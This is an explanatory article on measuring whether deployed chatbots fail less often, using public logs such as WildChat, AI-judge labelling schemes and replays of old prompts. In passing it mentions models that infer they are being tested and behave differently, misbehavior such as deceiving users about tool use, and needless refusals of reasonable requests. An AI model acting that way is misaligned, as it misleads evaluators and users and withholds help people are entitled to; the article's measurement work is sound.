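# Measuring whether deployed chatbots fail less often, using public conversation logs such as WildChat

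## What a chatbot failure rate is and how logs can show it changing

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write plausible replies. Some replies are wrong, and others miss what the user wanted. A chatbot's failure rate is how often this happens in real use. Companies regularly replace the models behind their chatbots, so a main reason to measure it is to find out whether newer models fail less often than the ones before them.

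A company can check whether its deployed chatbot is failing less often by looking at its production data, the private records of how people use the chatbot. Outsiders have to rely on public conversation logs such as WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in exchange for free access.

### What a log contains

A log is a collection of transcripts, and a transcript is the full text of one conversation between a user and a chatbot. A turn is one user message and the response to it. The 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) contributed 138,000 conversations with 825,000 turns, or about six turns per conversation. Conversations in public logs tend to be shorter. In one sample of 100,000 WildChat transcripts, 63% had only one turn.

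Each WildChat record also includes the role of each speaker, the order of the messages, the time and the model that replied, according to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a study of politeness and morality in human–AI dialogue. The time and the model matter most for measuring change, because researchers can use them to sort conversations by month or by model generation.

The usual alternative to a log is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that researchers write or select in advance. Benchmarks are convenient because they have an answer key. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, lists three weaknesses of the tests that companies run before releasing a model. The test set may leave out many uses of a chatbot. Its prompts are often deliberately difficult or adversarial, so the failure rate on them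 is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. And models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

Logs largely avoid these problems because nobody wrote the messages to test anything. They include things that a test writer would be unlikely to include. For example, 3% of the conversations in the WildChat sample used in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) consisted of a single message that only greeted the model. Logs also record what the user did next, which a list of questions and answers cannot. But logs have no answer key, so whoever labels them must work out from the text what the user wanted. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying human–AI interaction over time, says that field logs have much greater ecological validity (resemblance to real life) but that nobody designed them to diagnose causes.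 This second limitation causes most of the difficulties in reading a trend.

### Visible and invisible failures

Suppose a user has a recipe that calls for an oven at 180 degrees Celsius and asks a chatbot for the temperature in Fahrenheit. If the chatbot gives the correct answer, 356, and the user leaves to bake, the conversation is a success.

Now suppose the chatbot answers 320. If the user writes back that this looks too low and asks for the conversion again, the failure is visible, because the user noticed the problem and reacted to it. If the user writes "thanks" and sets the oven to 320, the failure is invisible, because the user shows no overt reaction to it. Apart from that number, the transcript looks just like the successful one. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), by Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof of the company Bigspin AI, builds its labelling scheme around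 this distinction and adds a "mixed" label for transcripts with both kinds of failure. The recipe conversation would be mixed if the user had also asked for half quantities, corrected the temperature, and never noticed that the chatbot had left the quantities unchanged.

Whether a failure is visible depends on the user as well as the answer. In a later study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof sorted WildChat users by their skill with AI and found that 59% of the most skilled group's failures were visible, against 12% for the least skilled. Visibility also depends on the format, because in a single-turn transcript the user says nothing after the response, so almost no failures can be visible. A log full of short conversations will have a high share of invisible failures whichever model produced it.

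### From labels to a rate

Once every transcript has a label, the failure rate F is a simple fraction:

F = failing transcripts ÷ all transcripts

The failure mix describes how the failures divide among types. For each type k, its share is

p_k = failing transcripts that contain type k ÷ all failing transcripts

If 400 of 1,000 transcripts contain a failure, F is 40%. Among those 400, the chatbot might state something false with confidence in 240 (60%), answer a question the user did not ask in 200 (50%), and repeat itself without making progress in 40 (10%). These shares add up to 120% because one transcript can contain several types of failure and counts once under each. Potts and Sudhof report shares this way for eight types of failure, which they call archetypes.

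Multiplying F by p_k gives the share of all transcripts that contain a given type of failure. Confident falsehoods appear in 24% of the transcripts here (40% × 60%). If a later sample has a failure rate of 10% and the same mix, they appear in 6%. The mix can therefore stay the same even when failures become much less common, as long as every type declines in the same proportion.

Both the numerator and the denominator of F depend on researchers' choices. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals from their WildChat sample, along with conversations that the dataset's own tags marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, so "all transcripts" in the denominator means only those that remained. Adding many simple greetings would lower the rate, because chatbots rarely fail at them. For the numerator, Potts and Sudhof count any response that is wrong, off-target or inadequate as a failure,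 and more than half of their transcripts fail by this broad definition. Williams and colleagues track 20 specific kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools, and some of these occur only a few times in 100,000 responses. The two sets of rates can't be used to compare models, because they count different things.

The failure rate also depends on whether researchers label whole conversations or single responses, and studies differ on this. A chatbot has more chances to fail in a longer conversation. If each response fails independently with probability q, then a conversation with n responses contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is about 5.9% when q is 1% and n is six. If conversations became longer, the rate per conversation would therefore rise even if the rate per response stayed the same.

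Labeling failures by hand takes a long time. Potts and Sudhof each began by reading 100 transcripts, which included hard analytical questions, complex computer code, conversations that switched between languages and references that assumed a deep knowledge of pop culture. They concluded that a thorough review of one transcript can take extensive research. Even at an optimistic five minutes each, one person would need about four working years to review 100,000 transcripts. Researchers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that reads transcripts and labels failures according to written instructions. The judge also makes mistakes, so the measured failure rate depends on the judge and its instructions.

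### What one percent means

Even a low failure rate can mean many failures, because chatbots handle so many messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier, according to figures that Potts and Sudhof take from *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). If 1% of those messages had received a failing response, there would have been 26 million failures a day, or about 300 every second. If 1% of conversations had failed instead, there would have been a little over 4 million failing conversations a day, assuming six messages per conversation, the average among the donors to *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

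Today's volume is probably higher. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from just over 700 million in mid-2025 according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If each user still sent as many messages as in 2025, the total would now be roughly 4.5 billion a day, and 1% of that would be 45 million. This estimate may be low, since people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

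Growth on this scale also means that the failure rate can fall while the number of failures rises. Daily volume rose almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, so the failure rate would have had to fall by about 83% over that year to keep the daily number of failures constant.

### Two ways to measure change

The more obvious method is to label logs from different times and compare the rates. This is a period comparison, so both the users and the models may differ between periods. Potts and Sudhof drew a sample that would suit this method for their study of skill, taking 1,000 WildChat transcripts from every month from May 2023 to July 2025. Samples of that size can reveal large changes but not small ones. If the true failure rate is 40%, chance alone will put most monthly figures between 37% and 43%. Rare failures require far more data. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that with 100,000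 responses, a failure must occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

A larger sample does not fix the other weakness of comparing periods, which is that many things change at once. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how chatbot use develops over time, found that information gathering in WildChat fell from 22.7% to 11.3%. Such shifts can change the failure rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If users bring equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 30%. If easy tasks grow to 80% of the traffic, the rate drops to 18%. Companies also adjust their chatbots without changing the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in service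 than they changed when the next model arrived, although updates to the chatbot's standing instructions make that comparison harder to interpret.

The other method is replay, in which researchers give old prompts to a newer model and label its new responses. Williams and colleagues pick a user message at random from the logs and keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix. The newer model writes the next response, and an AI judge labels it. In a single-turn conversation, the prefix is just the user's one message. Potts and Sudhof used only single-turn conversations for Future-2K, their replay of 2,000 WildChat prompts through four newer models.

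Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the mix of users or tasks cannot explain a difference between the old responses and the new ones. However, a replay measures only what Williams and colleagues call r(X → Y), the rate at which a new model X misbehaves on prefixes from the logs of an older model Y, and not r(X), the rate once X is in real use.

The two can differ for several reasons. The replay stops after the new response because nobody knows how the original user would have answered it, so problems that would have developed later in the conversation aren't counted. In a longer prefix, the newer model also has to continue from the older model's replies. People may now use chatbots for tasks that are rare in the old logs. Multimedia is now the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, and a replay of old text prompts will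 miss most of it.

A chatbot also differs from the model it runs on. Outside researchers usually reach a model through its API, the interface that companies provide for programmers, which bypasses the instructions and tools that surround the model in the chatbot. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge this limitation in their own replay. The main finding of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) is that this difference can matter.

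| Method | What stays the same | What changes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period comparison | The labelling method, if researchers apply one judge to all periods | Users, tasks, models and the product around them | How much of the change is due to the model |
| Replay | The prompts or prefixes, and the labelling method | The model, and often the setting in which it runs | Users' reactions to the new responses; tasks that are missing from the old logs |

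The two methods can give opposite results even when both are correct. The chatbot in the earlier example fails on 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and easy tasks make up 80% of its traffic, so its overall failure rate is 18%. If a new model halves both rates, to 5% and 25%, a replay of the old prompts would show the overall rate falling to 9%. But if users find the new model more capable and start giving it harder work, until hard tasks make up 80% of the traffic, the failure rate in the new logs would be 21%. The rate would have risen even though the new model fails half as often on both kinds of task.

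## The public conversation datasets and how they have been updated

WildChat is the most useful public log for tracking change because it is large, covers more than two years and records which model answered. Four other collections fill some of its gaps, but each has its own problems.

### Collecting WildChat

WildChat began in April 2023 with two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site for publishing small web applications. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, both through the API (Zhao, Ren et al., *WildChat*, 2024). Users did not need an account, but before chatting they had to accept an agreement about the collection and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second pop-up that the team could publish it.

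Because users had no accounts, the team had to work out which messages belonged to the same conversation. Each request to the model contained the whole conversation up to that point, so they matched requests by this shared history. They also used the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and the request headers, which include details such as the browser's version and preferred languages. They joined 2,713,695 turns into 1,054,528 conversations, kept back 14,743 conversations for the WildBench benchmark, and released the rest.

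To protect privacy, the team used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in ten languages. They also replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same address but does not reveal it, and added the user's country and state. Two conversations with the same hash probably came from the same connection, so the hash is the closest thing WildChat has to a user name.

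WildChat users chose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 themselves. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) reports that the two chatbots had separate entry points with the same interface. If people took their harder problems to GPT-4, its failure rate in WildChat would make it seem less reliable than it is. A change of model can also change how people write. Zhu and colleagues found that users quickly settle into fixed ways of phrasing requests, but that those who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started experimenting again.

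### The two releases

The first release has 1,039,785 conversations, from April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of them and GPT-4 about 24%. The GPT-4 data has a gap from July to October 2023, when the team suspended that chatbot to save money. Each model name covers three successive versions, so a failure rate for "GPT-3.5-Turbo" combines results from all three. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo alone accounts for 46% of the release.

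The second release, WildChat-4.8M, came out in August 2025 and extends the data to July 31, 2025. The team removed conversations that a filter had flagged for sexual content involving minors from an initial 4,804,190. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, 4,743,336 remain. GPT-4o answered 53% of them, GPT-4.1-mini (the newest model in the collection) 20%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo 18%. Most of the rest came from GPT-4, and about 123,000 came from o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

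Anyone can download a smaller version of this release with 3,199,860 conversations. It leaves out every conversation in which either of two automatic filters flagged a message as toxic. This removes 1.54 million conversations, almost a third of the full version. To get the full version, researchers must explain why they need toxic material, and the team rejects vague requests. The flagged material is mostly sexual. In the first release, sexual content made up 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged.

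This split matters for measuring failures because the filters check the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. If a chatbot replies to an innocent question with an insult, the whole transcript may be missing from the open, non-toxic version. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users' were. The chatbot's rate fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on June 27. Researchers who start from the open version can't see that drop. Those who combine releases also need to apply the same filter to all of them, since the first release's 1,039,785 conversations include toxic ones.

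Some records are hard to label because the chat window let users submit an empty message. The model sometimes responded as if they had asked for something, and an AI judge has no evidence for deciding whether such a response met the user's goal.

WildChat-4.8M appears to be the latest release as of December 2026. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a November study of how users scrutinize chatbot answers, uses data that end on July 31, 2025. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of response times, uses data with the same end date and describes WildChat-4.8M as the largest public release. WildChat-50M contains other models' responses to WildChat prompts and adds no new users.

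### Who and what is missing from WildChat

*Bowling with ChatGPT* counts each hashed address as one user and reports that the full version of WildChat-4.8M has 2.64 million users, nearly 95% of whom have a single conversation. Only 837 have at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity. The 95% figure is probably somewhat too high, since a person who chats at home and later on a phone can count as two users. Even so, researchers can rarely see how the same person fared with an old model and then with a new one, and failure rates from one month to the next come from mostly different people.

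A few IP addresses have an enormous number of conversations. Before analyzing the open version, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks or had more than 161 conversations. These 3,099 addresses made up less than 0.2% of the total but accounted for 21% of all conversations. Some of the heaviest traffic late in the data comes from programs that send templated prompts. A random sample of conversations is therefore far from a random sample of people.

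The people who found the service were unusual. Hugging Face mainly attracts programmers, and links to the chatbots circulated on several Reddit forums. About 30% of the IP addresses in the first release were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, so some people may have used the service for access as well as price. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site with accounts.

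Everyday consumer questions are scarce in WildChat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. Among users active on no more than ten days, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6% in WildChat. Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's most active users. Any failure rate for travel advice calculated from WildChat will be based on few examples.

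WildChat users also knew that others might read their messages, which could have led some to leave out personal matters. Because of this observer effect, the logs probably contain fewer questions about health, money or relationships than private conversations do, but nobody can measure the gap from WildChat alone.

Finally, the service always used the API rather than the ChatGPT product, so it lacked ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, its tools and its system prompt (its standing instructions). Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, notes on the project's website that GPT-4 might say it was GPT-3 when WildChat users asked its version, while the same model on the ChatGPT website answered correctly. Ai2 suggests that a system prompt on the ChatGPT website could explain the difference. The wrong answer in WildChat is a real failure, but ChatGPT users would not have seen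 it.

### Other collections

ShareChat does contain conversations from the commercial products. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude all let users create a public link to a conversation. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (*ShareChat*, 2025) searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for such links and collected 142,808 conversations. These averaged 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in the open version of WildChat. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the ShareChat conversations and Claude for less than 1%.

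ShareChat users chose which conversations to share after they ended, so the prospect of being studied did not affect what they wrote. But that choice creates a different bias. Yan and colleagues expect people to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and OpenAI's filter flags 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, about half the rate in WildChat. People may also share a chatbot's funniest mistakes. It is hard to say whether the failure rate is higher or lower in shared conversations than in conversations overall, and it could change only because people started sharing different things.

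ShareChat also covers different periods for different chatbots. Its ChatGPT conversations end in August 2025, its Grok conversations begin only in December 2024, and its Claude conversations have no dates. A difference between two chatbots may therefore partly reflect when the conversations took place. The team says it is still collecting conversations, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, which used a copy downloaded in August 2026, gives October 2025 as the end of the data.

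LMSYS-Chat-1M covers a much shorter period, April to August 2023, and contains one million conversations with 25 models. They took place on a demonstration page for the Vicuna model and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. All the questions come from human users, according to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), but many of those users had come to try out models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of hostility toward chatbots, describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with a high share of adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. Five months is too short to show a trend, so for measuring change, LMSYS-Chat-1M is mainly useful as a source of old prompts to replay.

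The French government's compar:IA is much more current. It is also an arena, where a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for the better answer before learning which models they were. The site opened to the public in October 2024. As Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues explain in *compar:IA* (2026), visitors tick a box to consent to the reuse of their data and need no account. The team leaves out any conversation in which software detects personal information, which is about 5% of conversations. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts, 89% of them in French.

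compar:IA is well suited to measuring change because it often selects models at random. Visitors can choose the models themselves, but *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that 72% of the clear votes in French come from random pairs. If an older and a newer model are on the site in the same months, random pairing gives them similar users and tasks, and when they are paired with each other, they answer the same prompt. WildChat has no such random pairing. The comparison works only while both models are available, and the site's users are not typical. Many schools use compar:IA, and its team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through an online course in digital skills.

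To find out whether models are failing less, researchers would need to label the answers themselves, because the votes also reflect how answers are presented. Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with bold text and a varied vocabulary tended to win more votes. When they adjusted the ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. From March 2026, the site sometimes saved money by showing a stored answer almost instantly instead of having the model write a new one. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of its clear votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the instant version incorrect.

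InVivoGPT, the collection of donated ChatGPT histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, comes closest to the data needed to study change. The researchers recruited the 300 donors through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The donors obtained their histories under European data protection law, which lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026, record which model was used and cover an average of 714 days per person. Most of the conversations took place before the study began, so the observer effect should be small.

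This makes it possible to follow one person through several generations of models in the real product. The sample is small, though, and it leaves out light users, because participants needed at least 100 conversations. The larger problem is that nobody else can apply a new definition of failure to these conversations, because the researchers promised not to share the data and will delete them within three years of finishing the project.

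| Collection | Period | Models | How users agreed | Value for tracking change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to July 2025 | OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1-mini | Opt-in agreement and second confirmation before chatting | More than two years of data, but few returning users |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | Those behind five commercial chatbots | Made the conversation public themselves | Real products, but users chose what to share and periods differ |
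| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 25 models | Website's terms of use | Too short for a trend; supplies old prompts |
| compar:IA | October 2024 onward; still collecting in 2026 | At least 119 by July 2026 | Consent checkbox | Random pairing of models, but mostly French and often from schools |
| InVivoGPT | December 2022 to January 2026 | Those behind ChatGPT | Paid donation of past conversations | Same people over time, but closed to other researchers |

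### How long new models take to appear

A new model appears in a public log only after the collecting service adopts it and the team publishes the conversations. Publication can take much longer than adoption. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, two weeks after the data in WildChat's first release ended, but the team did not publish WildChat's GPT-4o conversations until August 2025, 15 months after the launch. The same release included conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI had launched only four months earlier, in April 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, a week after the last WildChat conversation. Sixteen months later, WildChat still contains no conversations with GPT-5 or its successors.

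The delay is shorter at compar:IA, which publishes data continuously. Its July 8, 2026 release includes GPT-5.3 and a small model from the French company Mistral whose version number, 2603, stands for March 2026. The delay for the Mistral model was therefore about four months at most, and the model already had at least 100 clear votes in French.

None of the five collections includes GPT-6.1 Terra or any other model launched since early July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, 2026, according to *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian edition of its release notes. The July release of compar:IA came out three and a half months earlier, and the other four collections end earlier still. Until newer logs come out, outside researchers who want to test these models on ordinary users' requests have to give them old prompts.

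## How transcripts are labelled as failures

Researchers have to decide which answers are failures, whether they have fresh logs or new answers to old prompts. Potts and Sudhof developed their method on WildChat's first release. They selected 100,000 transcripts and had three newer models tag what happened in each turn. One of those models then used the tags to decide whether each transcript contained a failure and, if so, what type. They later applied the same procedure to the WildChat sample in their study of users' skill.

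### Choosing the transcripts

Potts and Sudhof began with the release's 478,498 English conversations. They left out immediate refusals, which usually followed an invalid message, and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to categorize. They drew the 100,000 transcripts at random from the rest.

Each step changes what the failure rate covers. The language filter alone drops 54% of the release, so the rate does not measure how well the models answered in Russian or Chinese.

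Leaving out refusals makes sense when the user sent an empty or garbled message, but a chatbot can also refuse a reasonable request, which the user would call a failure. Suppose an old model fails on 60 of 100 requests, and ten of those failures are needless refusals. Without the refusals, its measured failure rate is 50 out of 90, or 56%. A new model answers those ten requests well but does no better on the others, so it fails on 50 of 100. The true failure rate has fallen by ten percentage points, but the measured rate by only about six.

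Removing adversarial prompts avoids a dispute over what counts as a failure. If someone asks how to build a bomb, a refusal fails the user but is what the company wants. Removing ambiguous messages probably lowers the failure rate, since chatbots often guess wrong when they have to guess what someone wants.

None of these filters removes copies of popular prompts. In their later study, Potts and Sudhof found that 4,335 of 26,958 transcripts used variations of one prompt that went viral in 2023, which asks the chatbot to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney. All 4,335 date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of the sample up to then. The 100,000 transcripts come from the same period, so they probably include many more of these prompts. Models at the time often wrote instructions that did not match what the user had specified, so this one prompt may have noticeably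 raised the overall failure rate.

### Tagging the turns

In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each independently read every transcript and tag its turns. They choose from 63 signal tags, each recording one small observation.

Fifty of the tags describe the chatbot's behavior. Some mark problems, such as a factual error, false confidence, a missed intent or repetition. Others mark neutral or good behavior, such as giving an example, asking a clarifying question or acknowledging a correction. The other 13 tags describe the user's behavior, such as correcting the chatbot, repeating a request, expressing frustration, giving positive feedback or abandoning the thread.

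Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 largely wrote the tagging rules. They labelled 1,000 transcripts over several rounds, compared their results and revised their guidelines to reduce disagreement. Potts and Sudhof reviewed the results and told the models to try particular strategies, much as a supervisor would with human annotators.

### From tags to a label

In the second stage, Opus 4.6, now acting as the judge, reads a short report of the tags and of where the three models agreed and differed. It then assigns one of four labels: none, visible, invisible or mixed. Under its instructions, a failure is visible if the user corrects the chatbot, complains, asks a pointed question about the answer or repeats the request.

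The judge receives only the tags, not the transcript. Potts and Sudhof also tried giving it the transcript alone and the transcript with the tags, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed most often when given only the tags. However, the judge cannot correct errors from the first stage. If all three models overlook a mistake, it is missing from the report, and if they tag a correct statement as false, the judge has no text to check it against.

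If the label is invisible or mixed, the judge can also assign one or more of the eight archetypes. The table explains each one with an invented example.

| Archetype | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence trap | The chatbot states something false as if it were certain, and the user accepts it. | A user asks when a museum opens, gets a made-up time and says thanks. |
| The silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to something the user did not ask, and neither of them points this out. | A user wants a retirement speech for a colleague and gets tips on public speaking. |
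| The drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal, either gradually or suddenly. | A user asks for a week of cheap dinners, and the replies turn into an essay on nutrition. |
| The death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same response. | A user asks three times for a poem that does not rhyme and gets three that do. |
| The contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging the change. | The chatbot calls a plant safe for cats and later lists it as poisonous. |
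| The walkaway | The conversation ends with the user's goal unmet and no complaint. | A user asks for 20 baby names, gets eight and sends nothing more. |
| The partial recovery | The user or the chatbot notices a failure, but the chatbot fixes only part of it. | The chatbot corrects the flight date in an itinerary but leaves the hotel on the old date. |
| The mystery failure | The user does not get what they wanted, and none of the other types explains why. | A story follows every instruction but still misses what the user was after. |

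The death spiral and the partial recovery don't fit well in a list of invisible failures. A user who keeps correcting the chatbot is reacting to the failure, which makes it visible. Under the rules, a transcript with only visible failures gets no archetype, but the judge assigned archetypes to such transcripts. Potts and Sudhof count 7,632 of these cases, the same as their total for visible failures, so the judge apparently did this every time. In 30% of them, the archetype was the partial recovery.

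All 7,632 were counted only as visible failures, and their archetypes were ignored, to avoid inflating the share of invisible failures. The published breakdown of failures therefore understates how often chatbots get stuck in a loop or only partly fix a mistake.

### One transcript from start to finish

The paper's first version includes a WildChat conversation that shows how the labels work. The user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. The chatbot cited the FBI and named Baltimore, adding that crime statistics can vary by source. When the user asked for the number, it gave 348 homicides, most of them involving firearms. The user then asked about Chicago, and the chatbot gave 492, again mostly involving firearms. When the user asked which city had the most homicides, the chatbot answered Chicago, without mentioning that it had first named Baltimore.

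Under the current method, the three models would first tag each turn. The tags for factual error, false confidence and self-contradiction all seem to fit. The models would not need the crime statistics, because the chatbot's own figures cast doubt on its first answer.

The judge would then read the report of these tags. The user never said that anything was wrong, so the natural label is "invisible". The confidence trap archetype applies because the user did not challenge the first answer, and the contradiction unravel archetype applies because the chatbot switched cities without saying so. The transcript has the same two archetypes in the first version of the paper.

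Models could disagree even about this fairly clear case. According to the first version's annotation, the chatbot named Baltimore without hedging, but in the next sentence it warned that the statistics vary. One model might tag that warning as a proper hedge, and the report would then show disagreement about false confidence.

The user's last question is also close to the first one, and repeating a request counts as a visible reaction. If the models tagged it as a repeat, the judge could reasonably label the failure visible, and both archetypes would disappear from the results. The transcript would count as a failure either way, so the failure rate would stay the same, but the mix of failure types would change.

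### Results for the old logs

The judge found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 transcripts, or 63%.

| Label | Transcripts | Share of failures | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% | 49% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% | 8% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% | 6% |
| None | 37,443 | – | 37% |

A company that looks only for overt reactions, such as complaints and corrections, could flag up to 21% of failing transcripts. Potts and Sudhof conclude that it would catch just 12% of failures, which is slightly too pessimistic because users also react to a problem in the mixed transcripts. The company would still miss some of the problems in those mixed transcripts.

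The walkaway is the most common archetype, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Each appears in more transcripts than the visible label. Some archetypes, such as the confidence trap and the contradiction unravel, occur together more often than chance would predict. The Baltimore conversation contains both. These two are also associated with factual topics, so the mix of failures depends partly on what people ask about.

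The judge labels only ten transcripts as the mystery failure. Potts and Sudhof take this as evidence that the other seven archetypes cover nearly everything, but the low number reflects the judge's instructions more than how well those archetypes explain the failures. The judge is told to use the mystery failure sparingly and to prefer any other archetype that fits even partially. One of these, the walkaway, fits almost any conversation in which the user did not get what they needed and did not complain.

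### How the definitions affect the rate

The AI judge also counts answers that are merely inadequate, a broad category, so a failure rate of 63% does not mean that 63% of conversations were useless. In another example from the first version, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for leading the first meeting of a school's professional learning community, a group of teachers who work together to improve their teaching. The chatbot suggested welcoming the members, starting with an icebreaker and agreeing on guidelines. The judge called this a failure because the chatbot had not asked about the grade level, the subject or the group's focus. The answer also ran over 75 words, but many teachers would probably have found it usable.

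The wording of the "none" label may raise the failure rate further. According to the instructions, this label usually goes with a quality rating of "good". In the paper's first version, the next rating down is "acceptable", for conversations that work but have hidden weaknesses. A judge that follows this guidance will probably count many "acceptable" conversations as failures too.

A transcript is labelled as a failure if it contains a visible failure anywhere. If a programmer points out a bug and the chatbot fixes it in the next reply, the transcript still counts as a failure, even though the programmer leaves with working code. The measured failure rate is therefore higher than the share of users who left without what they needed. A new model could also be much better at repairing its mistakes without having a lower failure rate.

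A judge labels a conversation a walkaway if it finds an unmet goal, an incomplete final answer and no further message from the user. But every conversation ends with no further message, whether the user gave up or had enough to go on. Potts and Sudhof suggest that walkaways are so common because failures often drive users away, but the log would look the same if many of those users had left satisfied. The judge's opinion of the last answer is what separates a walkaway from a success, so a stricter judge will find more walkaways in the same log.

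Some users who seem to give up after an answer they dislike may instead rephrase the question in a new conversation. WildChat stores that conversation as a separate transcript, so the first transcript shows no sign of the user's reaction, and the judge will probably label the failure invisible.

The failure rate can be far lower with a narrower definition of failure and a different judge. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, with a single prompt to find examples of chatbot failures for testing search systems. The model read 507,729 English WildChat conversations from 2025 and flagged 14,743 (2.9%).

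Newer models wrote most of the answers in the 2025 conversations, so real improvement may explain part of the gap between 63% and 2.9%. Automated traffic explains little of the gap. Tchuindjo and colleagues found that 30.9% of the conversations belonged to sets of at least 100 identical copies, most likely sent by programs. Even if none of those copies had been flagged, the rate among the remaining conversations would be only 4.2%.

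The definitions differ much more. The prompt mainly covers cases where the chatbot broke a formatting rule, ignored part of an instruction, changed something without good reason or failed to correct its own incorrect output. It also has a catch-all for other departures from the user's request, but no criterion for whether the answer was good enough. Under this prompt, the directions for the teachers' meeting would fail for exceeding 75 words. If they had stayed within the limit, they would probably pass, but Potts and Sudhof's judge could still mark them as a failure for being too generic.

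## Replaying old prompts through newer models

An early and widely reported replay used test questions instead of logs. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. This direct comparison was possible because OpenAI offered both versions through its API.

### The prime-number test

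The best-known result came from the first version of the study, which tested GPT-4 on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some news outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" or 0% by always answering "no", without checking any of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-4's lower score on the original test came from a change in which answer it guessed, not from a loss of ability.

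Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On this balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

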